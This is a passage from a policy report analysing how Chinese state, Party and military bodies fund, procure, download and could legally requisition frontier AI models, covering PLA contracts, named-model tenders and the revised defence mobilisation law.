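MOST lost its lead on AI rules but moved closer to the Party leadership by becoming the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. The commission replaced four government leading groups, the most important chaired by the premier. According to *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025), the commission reviews national science strategies, chooses major projects, and coordinates the national laboratories and cooperation between civilian and military science. MOST drafts the details, and the Politburo Standing Committee approves the main plans.

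Cheung thinks that choosing projects is probably the commission's top priority, but its choices are mostly secret. It did not announce its first meeting. A report by Beijing's city science office later revealed that the commission had met three times by the start of 2024. Yin Hejun has said that the new arrangements were speeding up development in fields including AI. He also said that the commission had approved several major national projects, but Cheung found that only one, on deep-earth exploration and minerals, was public. The state could therefore have a large AI project that it has not announced, but none of this is evidence that it does.

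State research money also tends to go to organisations other than those that build frontier models. Cheung describes about two dozen national consortia in fields such as industrial software and computing networks. Central state-owned companies lead them, with universities and private firms as members. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not central state-owned companies.

MOST kept control of basic research programmes, the national laboratories and the main fund for scientific grants, but handed its high-technology zones to MIIT. MOST had done the early work on ethics review for science, but MIIT led the final version of the rules in 2025. MOST's remaining influence over frontier models comes mainly from funding research and advising the leadership.

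Cheung also lists two other bodies that work in the commission's field. The Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission handles technologies with both civilian and military uses, and a CMC leading group known as 995 handles defence science. He expects the new commission to manage mainly the civilian side of strategic technologies such as AI and to leave military work to those two bodies and the CMC's own science commission. Ding runs the new commission, but Cheung expects Xi to keep the final say over its work.

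### Funds, loans and private money

The largest published sums for Chinese technology measure very different things.

| Sum | Date | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 344 billion yuan | May 2024 | Registered capital of the third national chip fund, mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors | Pledged, with shareholders paying in stages |
| About 60 billion yuan | January 2025 | Size of the national AI industry fund | Pledged, partly by the chip fund |
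| At least 380 billion yuan | February 2025 | Alibaba's planned investment in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years | Announced by the company |
| Nearly 1 trillion yuan | March 2025 | Money that the NDRC hoped a new national venture fund would attract over its 20-year life | Target |
| 3.63 trillion yuan | End of 2025 | Bank loans to small and medium technology firms | Lent, but not only for AI |

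Adding these sums together would be misleading. The chip fund invests in the AI fund, so some money would be counted twice. The venture fund's trillion yuan includes money from local governments and private investors, and covers many technologies besides AI. Alibaba's figure includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers. The loan total comes from Triolo, who also reports that some big banks were aiming for around 30 per cent growth in lending to innovative companies. Banks expect borrowers to repay, so the subsidy in a loan is much smaller than the amount lent.

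The state set up its first government venture capital funds in 2005, before the AI boom, and officials created an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. The 2017 plan directed this existing system toward AI. Private investors were concentrated on the coast, so the government funds also brought money to inland regions that had little.

Private investment has been much more volatile. Chinese start-ups received 11 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2016 and 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of the American share. In the first quarter of 2025, just after DeepSeek's success, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was nearly 50 per cent lower than a year earlier. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the fall to slow growth, regulation and geopolitical risk, and reports that state-owned companies and local governments took the lead in new projects.

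The leading developers are funded in different ways. Alibaba is a very large company with its own revenue. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Zhipu and MiniMax went public in early 2026. Zhipu also has state shareholders, because funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it in March 2025.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee put more weight on state support. They say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while selling models at prices American companies struggle to match. The committees are critics of Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress this support. But Zhipu's shareholders fit their description, and state support could be very important to a loss-making start-up even if private investors had put in more money.

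Subsidised computing is the hardest part to count. A government can lease or buy data-centre capacity and let companies use it below cost, which reduces a developer's bills without appearing as an investment in the developer. Companies rarely publish the full cost of training a model, let alone who paid for it. The view that private capital covers most of the cost is therefore inferred from who owns the companies and runs their computers, and the inference is stronger for Alibaba than for Zhipu.

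### What the PLA spends on AI

China's published defence budget has no line for AI, so outside researchers have to estimate the PLA's AI spending. The best-known estimate comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They estimated from 343 AI contracts in 2020 public procurement records that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems.

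Public records leave out secret purchases, and estimating a yearly total from a sample of contracts requires assumptions about what the sample misses. The researchers also had to decide which products counted as AI, and suppliers have reasons to use that label generously. Equipment contracts give little information about salaries or research inside military institutes. The figure also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what the PLA spends on large models now.

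In 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, two researchers at the same centre, published a broader, provisional estimate. They put military spending on AI research and development in 2018 at between $300 million and $2.7 billion, and civilian government spending at between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion. Because the figures cover the same year, they can be compared, and they suggest that the civilian side probably spent more, although the ranges overlap.

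Alibaba's investment plan for 2025 to 2028 averages roughly $17 billion a year, about ten times the 2021 estimate of the PLA's purchases in 2020. Company investment and military purchases are not really comparable, and the figures cover different years. Still, the PLA estimate would have to be about ten times too low to match the investment of even one leading company, though a large secret programme could account for an error of that size.

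### Who speaks for China abroad

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, and the Chinese readout also listed MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Party body for foreign policy. It listed no military body. However, Sheehan, with some doubt, lists only the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department on the American side. The PLA's absence is therefore weak evidence about its role in China, since the Pentagon was apparently absent too.

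The Geneva talks stalled. The Carnegie Endowment says the American team included technical experts, while the Chinese team focused more on foreign affairs. Asia Society blames both governments for relying on generalists with no authority over frontier models. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society described this as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Xi also chairs the CMC, which commands China's nuclear weapons.

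Xi and President Trump agreed on a new dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Sheehan suggested He Lifeng as the natural counterpart to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, because the two already ran the trade talks. Sheehan also thought the NDRC or the foreign ministry might lead the delegation. He noted reports that Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, had helped arrange the dialogue.

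That prediction was right about He. According to MOFCOM's statement on the September trade talks, He and Bessent lead the AI dialogue as part of the existing trade consultations. They held the first round during those talks and agreed to another by the end of November. The ministry did not list the other Chinese participants. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the subject one sentence. Lü Ningsi, a commentator for the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, described the dialogue as an American initiative and noted that Washington kept its chip export controls off the agenda.

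The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, the Russian news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying they were building direct links so that each could warn the other of a serious incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the September summit also produced a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. An accident involving a PLA system could fall under either arrangement, and the published descriptions do not make clear which one officials would use.

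He Lifeng's leadership makes sense given the NDRC's role at home, since he used to run that agency and still has allies there. The foreign ministry has less domestic influence. Its arms control department coordinates AI diplomacy, and the ministry's spokesperson still describes the United Nations as the main channel for global AI governance, as in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the NDRC, the CAC or the PLA. An agreement that limited military AI would need someone with authority over the CMC, which He Lifeng does not have.

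Some of China's technical contacts abroad go through the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Sheehan traces it to 2024, when the United States was about to host a new network of government AI safety institutes. Foreign contacts told Chinese experts that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Several agencies competed to control the new body, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations. Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government.

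The association's members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research institute under MIIT. Some members test models, but the association does not. Asia Society finds that China has no agency with both the technical skill to judge frontier risks and the authority to act on them. The NDRC's AI work is mainly about data centres and industry. If a company built a strategically decisive system, the agency coordinating AI policy might depend on the company, or on a laboratory with no official power, to learn how capable the system was.

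### What the money buys

State support gives officials influence over companies. Johnson (2025) argues in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* that private AI firms must now align with the Party's goals to receive it. He points to a 2025 plan under which firms in major state projects must contribute some of their intellectual property to national pools and accept centralised arbitration. Of these funding arrangements, this one comes closest to a claim on the technology itself. Johnson does not describe any company having to hand over a model's weights, and a patent pool can work without that.

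Officials can also control a company that relies little on state funding. DeepSeek's backing came from a hedge fund, yet authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. These powers come from the police, the Party and the secrecy laws, and do not depend on the state owning shares.

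A state shareholder can vote on a company's directors, object to a sale and ask for its accounts, but owning shares does not give it a copy of the model weights. A bank that lends to a developer or a ministry that pays for its research doesn't get a copy either, unless the contract provides for one.

Subsidised computing brings the state closer to custody of a model, because a model has to be on a computer to be trained or run. A data centre's operator has physical access to its machines, even if encryption and access controls make the weights hard to take. If a company trained a frontier model in a state-run centre, the state would be much closer to holding the model than if it had bought a tenth of the company's shares. The five-year plan, however, steers customers toward large clouds run by companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and an official who wanted the weights of a model on those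 machines would still need the company to hand them over.

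## What AI does the Central Military Commission control itself?

The CMC's organisations develop and buy AI for particular military jobs, such as recognising targets, guiding drones and sorting intelligence. They also ask suppliers for commercial language models that can run on closed military networks. There is no public evidence that any CMC organisation trains a frontier model.

### The organisations that deal with AI

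Until 2015, four "general departments", led by army officers, ran most of the PLA and also served as the headquarters of the ground forces. Xi abolished all four in the reorganisation of 2015 and 2016. According to Saunders and colleagues, much of their work moved into the CMC's enlarged staff. Most of the units that carried out space, cyber and electronic warfare and signals intelligence (intercepting communications) went to a new Strategic Support Force.

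That force lasted a little over eight years. In April 2024 Xi replaced it with three smaller forces, for space, cyberspace and military networks. All three report directly to the CMC.

| Organisation | Main work | Likely connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff Department | Command and control, campaign planning, joint training | Systems that help commanders to plan and decide |
| Equipment Development Department | Weapons research and testing, procurement, information systems | Oversight of large purchases |
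| CMC Science and Technology Commission | Advice on weapons development, links with the defence industry | Early research with possible military uses |
| Academy of Military Sciences | The PLA's leading research institute | Adapting existing models to military tasks |
| National University of Defense Technology | Engineering research and officer education | Supercomputing, drones, electronic warfare |
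| Cyberspace Force | Cyber espionage, signals intelligence, electronic warfare | Hacking tools, analysis of intercepted material |
| Information Support Force | Military networks and data | The networks on which the PLA's models would run |
| Aerospace Force | Satellites and space operations | Analysis of satellite data |

The last column is partly inference, since the PLA does not publish a division of labour for AI and may not have a clear one. Saunders and colleagues reported in 2019 that the PLA wanted to split weapons research between the Equipment Development Department, the services and the theatre commands, but they could not tell how the split would work. Writers often compare the CMC Science and Technology Commission with DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky early research. Kim, a lawyer, warns against treating the two as equivalent in the self-published study *Science and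 Technology Commission of the CMC*, because there is little primary-source evidence on the commission's budget, staff and projects.

It is also unclear who is running some of these bodies. In August 2026 the legislature removed two generals from the CMC, including Liu Zhenli, who had headed the Joint Staff Department. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) cites observers who said that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts.

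Xi's own instructions are about using AI. At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, he told the PLA to strengthen "the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). He added that combat capability remains the test of modernisation. The speech fits what the PLA's researchers and buyers are visibly doing, but it can't rule out an order to build a general-purpose model, because such an order would be secret.

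### What military researchers build

Most published military work starts from a model someone else trained. The best-known early case is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that six researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Sciences, made it by adapting Llama 2 13B, Meta's small open-weight model.

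Military researchers also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that institutions linked to the PLA widely use the technique. In one paper, researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They did this because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. The finished model could run entirely inside military networks.

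Other teams in the review wanted models small enough to run on a vehicle. A group at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could keep analysing video after losing communications. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Such models also have to be fast, and they can be very useful to a navy even if they are far from the frontier.

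*Artificial Eyes*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, similarly judges that the PLA and the defence industry have probably recognised the limits of general-purpose models for intelligence work and are prioritising specialised ones built on models from companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta.

DataExa, a private company based in Xiamen, sells what may be the closest thing to a dedicated military language model. It launched the model, Tianji, in 2023 in versions from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters. The 130-billion version has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.3. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter China: Technosphere, lists the Joint Staff Department, the Equipment Development Department and the CMC Science and Technology Commission among DataExa's customers. It also repeats a claim that a joint operations centre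 used Tianji to cut the cycle of assessing a threat, assigning targets and judging the damage to eight seconds.

These details seem to come mostly from DataExa's own publicity. The customer list still includes the Strategic Support Force, which no longer exists, so it may not show who uses the product now. But if the list is roughly right, three of the CMC's central organs got a language model from a private supplier.

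### Could the PLA be training a frontier model in secret?

Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, who study Chinese procurement at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have read thousands of the PLA's AI-related documents. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government are developing the country's most capable models.

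The computing power that PLA units publicly request is also tiny compared with what frontier training uses. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American law bars from export to China. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers usually use for training. Sixteen of them running continuously at full speed would need about 200 years to reach 10^26 operations, one of the thresholds in the October draft export list. The laboratory instead wanted the chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two existing models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.

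PLA units also seek computing power from outside suppliers. In July 2024, one unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,100 processor cores running for a year, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they could not determine from their documents how much of it the PLA obtained or uses.

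All of this comes from public documents, and a secret programme would not advertise for chips. How much we can infer from a lack of public evidence therefore depends on the size of the project. A military institute could train a mid-sized model on a few hundred chips in a secure building, and outsiders would probably never know. They would probably notice a training run that reached 10^26 operations in three months. It would take about 13,000 H100s at their theoretical peak and perhaps 30,000 at realistic speeds, which would draw tens of megawatts. China is short of advanced chips, so the companies would notice losing that many. The project would also need experienced researchers, most of whom work for the companies and have public careers.

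This conclusion is only probable, because the PLA could use part of a state data centre or have a company train the model for it on the company's own machines, and neither would look unusual from outside. Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) cites experts who say the extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite its public displays of drones and "robot dogs".

What PLA units do ask for is better evidence. If the CMC had its own frontier model and shared it widely, a unit equipping a command system or a cyber training centre would have little reason to ask for DeepSeek. A strong military model in general use is therefore very unlikely. A model that one bureau keeps to itself is harder to rule out, because other units would not know about it and would keep buying commercial products.

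### Who sells AI to the PLA

In the largest public study of the PLA's AI suppliers, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, then checked a sample by hand.

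The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies where company websites showed the link. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

Nearly three-quarters of the 338, or 243, were nontraditional vendors, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. The 243 vendors won 764 contracts in total, more than the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

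The state-owned enterprises won most of the recorded contract value, with $242.9 million against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for the research institutions. The nontraditional vendors, which are companies without declared state ownership, were 72 per cent of the repeat suppliers but received about 26 per cent of the recorded value. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for the state-owned enterprises. Just over a quarter of the notices gave no value, so the shares are approximate.

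Eleven of the top 15 contract winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned enterprise. The leading nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 for products including a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-support system.

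iFlytek Digital also shows how much depends on the definition of a private company. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build the state's surveillance systems, until 2021. Reports then indicated that iFlytek had sold its shares, but executives of iFlytek were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new owner. It counts as a nontraditional vendor because it does not declare a state owner. McFaul and colleagues say that many of the 243 almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state.

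The bids give some evidence of real competition. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. But the notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so these rates leave out companies that came fourth or lower and companies that never bid.

In the study, "AI-related" covers language models, but also drones, virtual reality, logistics systems, smart manufacturing and data processing. The study is therefore good evidence that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of companies, but weak evidence about frontier models. Contracts with a stated value totaled $535.5 million over two years, far less than the older estimate of $1.6 billion a year for the PLA's AI purchases.

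Secret contracts are missing too, and they probably differ from public ones in more than size. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only work, which helps explain why so many firms bid for small sums. State-owned defence companies have decades of experience with classified work, so private firms may play a smaller role overall than they do in public contracts. This is a guess, however, and private firms can also qualify for classified projects.

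The PLA's AI purchases continued to grow, with AI-related award notices rising by about a fifth, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which units describe what they want before a contract is awarded. It focused on command, intelligence and targeting systems.

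### Requests for commercial models by name

By late 2024, PLA units had begun to name specific commercial models in their procurement notices. Some of the records come from an investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee published with the House Select Committee on China in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the military part of the investigation. The three entries for 2025 in the table below are from McFaul and Bresnick.

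| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to run on a military office network and adapt there | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber range for a unit in Anhui Province | DeepSeek "and other large models" |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a research laboratory | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | A system for translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek |
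| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Development of software and AI agents on a network with no internet connection | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

A cyber range is a closed set of computers on which people practise attacking and defending networks. The July 2026 notice specified that DeepSeek should support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The same two phrases appear in the notice from Anhui 16 months earlier. They may be standard wording that different units copy, or both notices may belong to one project, in which case the PLA was still trying to buy in 2026 something it had wanted since early 2025.

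These records show only what units wanted. IANS points out that the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The committees are political bodies, both chaired by Republicans, and their position is clear from the title of the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Military purchases support their argument, so they had an incentive to choose the most alarming notices rather than count the routine ones. McFaul and Bresnick were also arguing for tighter controls on chips.

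Still, it is safe to conclude that PLA units want DeepSeek's models, because people with different aims have found the same pattern. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, counted dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters journalists checked part of this themselves, and their report in BusinessWorld describes a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, though they could not verify every tender that Jamestown had seen.

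It is less clear that the PLA wants these models badly. Its procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen notices in six months is a very small share. Military researchers also disagree about DeepSeek. Jamestown cites engineers at the National University of Defense Technology who recommend it for electronic warfare and for drones with little computing power. Specialists at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy think DeepSeek's R1 model is too big for small unmanned vehicles, while its V3 model reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others worry that an enemy could study or manipulate open software.

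### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the military's Cyberspace Force visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a frontier developer, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They said with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

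American intelligence agencies normally use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks strong corroboration. The committees may have used it more loosely. They did not say what the visitors discussed. The House Homeland Security Committee says the investigators received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so some of the basis for the claim may be secret. No other public source confirms the visits.

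Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, and a cyber unit would have had an obvious interest in seeing it early. But the visits began before August, and the PLA already wanted GLM models for office work in 2024. The officers might have come to buy software, see a demonstration, report a security problem or recruit staff. Even if the committees are right that a channel exists, it would fall well short of control, because the company's managers would still decide whether to provide any model the visitors asked for.

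### What a downloaded model gives the PLA

The PLA can use many of Zhipu's, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models without going through the companies. Someone can download the weights, copy them to a drive and carry it to a closed network. Technicians there can load the model on the unit's own servers, train it further on military documents and connect it to other software. The developer cannot see what users ask the model or switch the copy off, and may never know that it exists.

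American companies use the same route. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on US servers for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA notice that names Qwen is therefore no evidence that Alibaba agreed to supply the armed forces, or that anyone asked it to.

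Of the five powers, the PLA has custody of its copy and authority to use it, and it needs nobody's permission for either. This gives it more control than a civilian ministry gets from registering a model or buying shares in its developer. Having its own copy also suits military users, who can't send secret questions to a company's website.

The equipment needed to run all but the largest models is affordable. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights fill 320 gigabytes, which six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each could just hold. China: Technosphere gives a similar set of six chips as the requirement for DataExa's largest model. Kimi K3, with more than 2 trillion parameters, would need more than 30 such chips just to store its weights, and more to run the model and serve more than a few users. A theatre command could afford that, but a brigade probably could not.

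The PLA does not have the training data, code or records of failed experiments behind the weights. The company keeps these, and its researchers know why they made each choice. PLA technicians can adapt a finished model to a narrow task, which takes far less computing power and skill than training one. To make its successor, they would need skilled researchers and a very large computing cluster, and both are mainly at the companies and the big cloud operators.

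A copied model also becomes outdated. The GLM models that a PLA office wanted in October 2024 are now more than two years old, a long time in this field. The PLA can replace them with newer ones as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, as they do now. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open-weight model. But the PLA has no say in the next release, which Moonshot's managers will decide within limits that civilian regulators set and may tighten.

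The American armed forces can also download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any advantage for the PLA would have to come from combining the model with secret data that nobody else has.

A strategically decisive system would almost certainly begin as an unpublished model on a company's own computers. GLM-5.3 was still unpublished for a few weeks in 2026, between Zhipu's announcement and the release of the weights, and anyone in the PLA who wanted it then had to go through Zhipu.

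## How could a model pass from a company to the military?

The PLA can buy a model from a company in peacetime, but it has no general legal power to enter the company and take one. In an emergency, a civilian government can seize property on the PLA's behalf. The Party leadership can also tell the company what it wants. Different people authorize the transfer in each case, and the company loses more in some cases than in others.

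### Buying it

A purchase involves the fewest people. A PLA unit or procurement office picks the product, and the company's managers decide whether to sell. Large purchases go up to the CMC's Equipment Development Department, and a major weapon would need Xi's approval.

The contract determines what a PLA unit gets. An ordinary software licence might give it one finished copy of the model to run on its own servers. The PLA could also ask for the training code, future versions or a promise not to sell to anyone else, but a company that depends on many customers has good reason to refuse exclusivity.

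Refusing to sell to the military at all may be riskier. Under the April 2026 draft of the revised defence mobilisation law, published by NPC Observer, a government could compel a company to comply and fine it for refusing or deliberately delaying military procurement. The clause is not expressly limited to wartime, but the draft's main procurement duties begin only after the state declares mobilisation.

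### Military-civil fusion and its successor

Military-civil fusion is the policy of making civilian firms, universities and research serve the armed forces as well as the economy. Xi promoted it heavily in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Party created the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission to run it, with Xi as chairman. The commission's members lead the most powerful Party, state and military organisations, so it is one of the few bodies where a vice-premier and a general can settle a dispute about a shared project.

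Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, describes how officials first advertised fusion with policy documents and trade fairs, then censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism grew. Xi had already given the commission another phrase in 2017, the "integrated national strategic system", which Cheung shortens to national strategic integration. Five major state and military outlets mentioned it fewer than 20 times a year on average until 2021, but 127 times in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi discussed it with military delegates to the legislature.

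National strategic integration is broader than fusion and is meant to pool resources across civilian and military bodies, central and provincial governments, and state and private companies. Xi's priorities for it in 2023 included joint innovation on strategic projects, larger reserves and closer coordination between economic and defence planning. He Kun of the PLA's National Defence University says the fusion commission designs, coordinates and supervises the new system. Cheung expects the Central Science and Technology Commission to share that work.

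The phrase now has legal standing. It appears in the final version of the mobilisation law, though it was missing from Article 4 of the April draft. It is also the heading of Chapter 56 of the five-year plan published in March, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*.

Published descriptions list planning and supervision as the fusion commission's tasks, and none mentions a power to order a private company to hand over its property. The commission could tell a ministry, a province and a PLA unit to cooperate on a model, and it could settle disputes among them. The ministry or the province would probably contact the company.

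### Mobilisation

Defence mobilisation is the legal process for turning civilian resources into military ones. Thorne (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described it as the way authorities draw on the whole economy when state and military reserves fall short. Mobilisation carries the broadest powers over private property.

The standing committee of China's legislature revised the National Defence Mobilisation Law on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. Article 17 of the new text, available in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), makes a National Defence Mobilisation Commission responsible for organising and coordinating mobilisation under the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Party centre. Under the old law, translated in LexisNexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic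 of China* (2010), the State Council and the CMC "jointly lead" mobilisation.

Under Article 14, the State Council and the CMC still jointly ask the standing committee to declare general or partial mobilisation, and they jointly organise it after Xi, as president, has issued the order. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, concluded that the revision was not revolutionary but in effect cut state bodies out of the decision. This is plausible as a description of the politics, but on paper the legislature and the State Council both keep their roles in the process.

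Article 14 also lets the State Council and the CMC take the measures in the law at once if a direct threat requires an immediate response, reporting to the standing committee at the same time. This power dates from 2010, but the revision made the grounds for using it vaguer. The threat can be to China's "development interests", so an American lead in AI might qualify. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) argued that Beijing could potentially use the revised law short of war.

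The 2020 revision of the National Defence Law had already added "development interests" as grounds for mobilisation. It also required the State Council and the CMC to have a standing mechanism for coordinating on major questions. This changed their relationship less than it may appear, because they already shared responsibility for defence research, production and spending, and could hold coordination meetings, under the previous version, available as China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defence*.

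China Brief's *National Defense Mobilization* points to a change in how the State Council's role is worded. The State Council used to "direct and administer" mobilisation work, and since 2020 it has had to develop, organise and implement it. In this reading, civilian bodies administer the work while the military sets the requirements and may oversee the results, so the State Council has gained more work but little more say over its purpose.

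The PLA had previously done much of that administration itself. Five of the old mobilisation commission's six working offices were inside the PLA's general departments. Since the end of 2022, provinces and cities have had their own mobilisation offices, which answer to the NDRC. A PLA unit that wanted a company's computers in an emergency would therefore depend on the same civilian agency that wants those computers for economic growth. RAND's *China’s Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System* predicts that the NDRC will struggle with such competing demands.

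### What the state can seize

Under the April draft, a PLA unit states what property it needs, and a government at county level or above requisitions it, registers it and gives the owner a receipt. The government can do this only after mobilisation is declared and only if reserves cannot meet the need in time. In November, a mobilisation office in Nanjing described the final law to local residents and business managers in similar terms, according to 扬子晚报's *国防动员人人有责* (2026). Homes, household necessities and essential supplies for nurseries and care homes are exempt, but AI companies have no such exemption.

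The Institute for the Study of War also stressed a change from requisition, which is temporary, to expropriation, which takes ownership. A chapter heading in the final law includes both words, while the April draft had only requisition. However, China Daily's text of the 2020 defence law already covers losses from both, so the new heading may only bring the two laws into line. The difference matters less for model weights than for ships, because the army could keep copies of the weights after returning the hard drive.

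It is also unclear whether model weights count as property that a government can requisition. The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and "other materials" used for production, services or daily life. A data centre plainly fits this definition, but a file of model weights fits it less clearly.

Another chapter of the draft requires organisations with military production or repair tasks to store the data and software they need, and requires their suppliers to serve them first once mobilisation begins. Kyodo reported on 1 October that the final law had added data and software to the required reserves. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, concluded that models like Kimi K3 exist within a legal system that treats them as mobilisable assets. She is right that planners can count on the companies. But the clauses on software require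 companies to supply it, and a company could perhaps do so by giving a military contractor priority access to a model while keeping the weights. Officials who wanted more than access could rely on another clause allowing "other special measures", and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to stop them.

The draft's powers over people are clearer. Once the state declares mobilisation, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe defence service, and the age limits do not apply to specialists with rare skills. People supporting combat operations take orders from the military while their employers keep paying them. AI engineers could therefore work under military orders while remaining on their company's payroll.

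### Intelligence and secrecy laws

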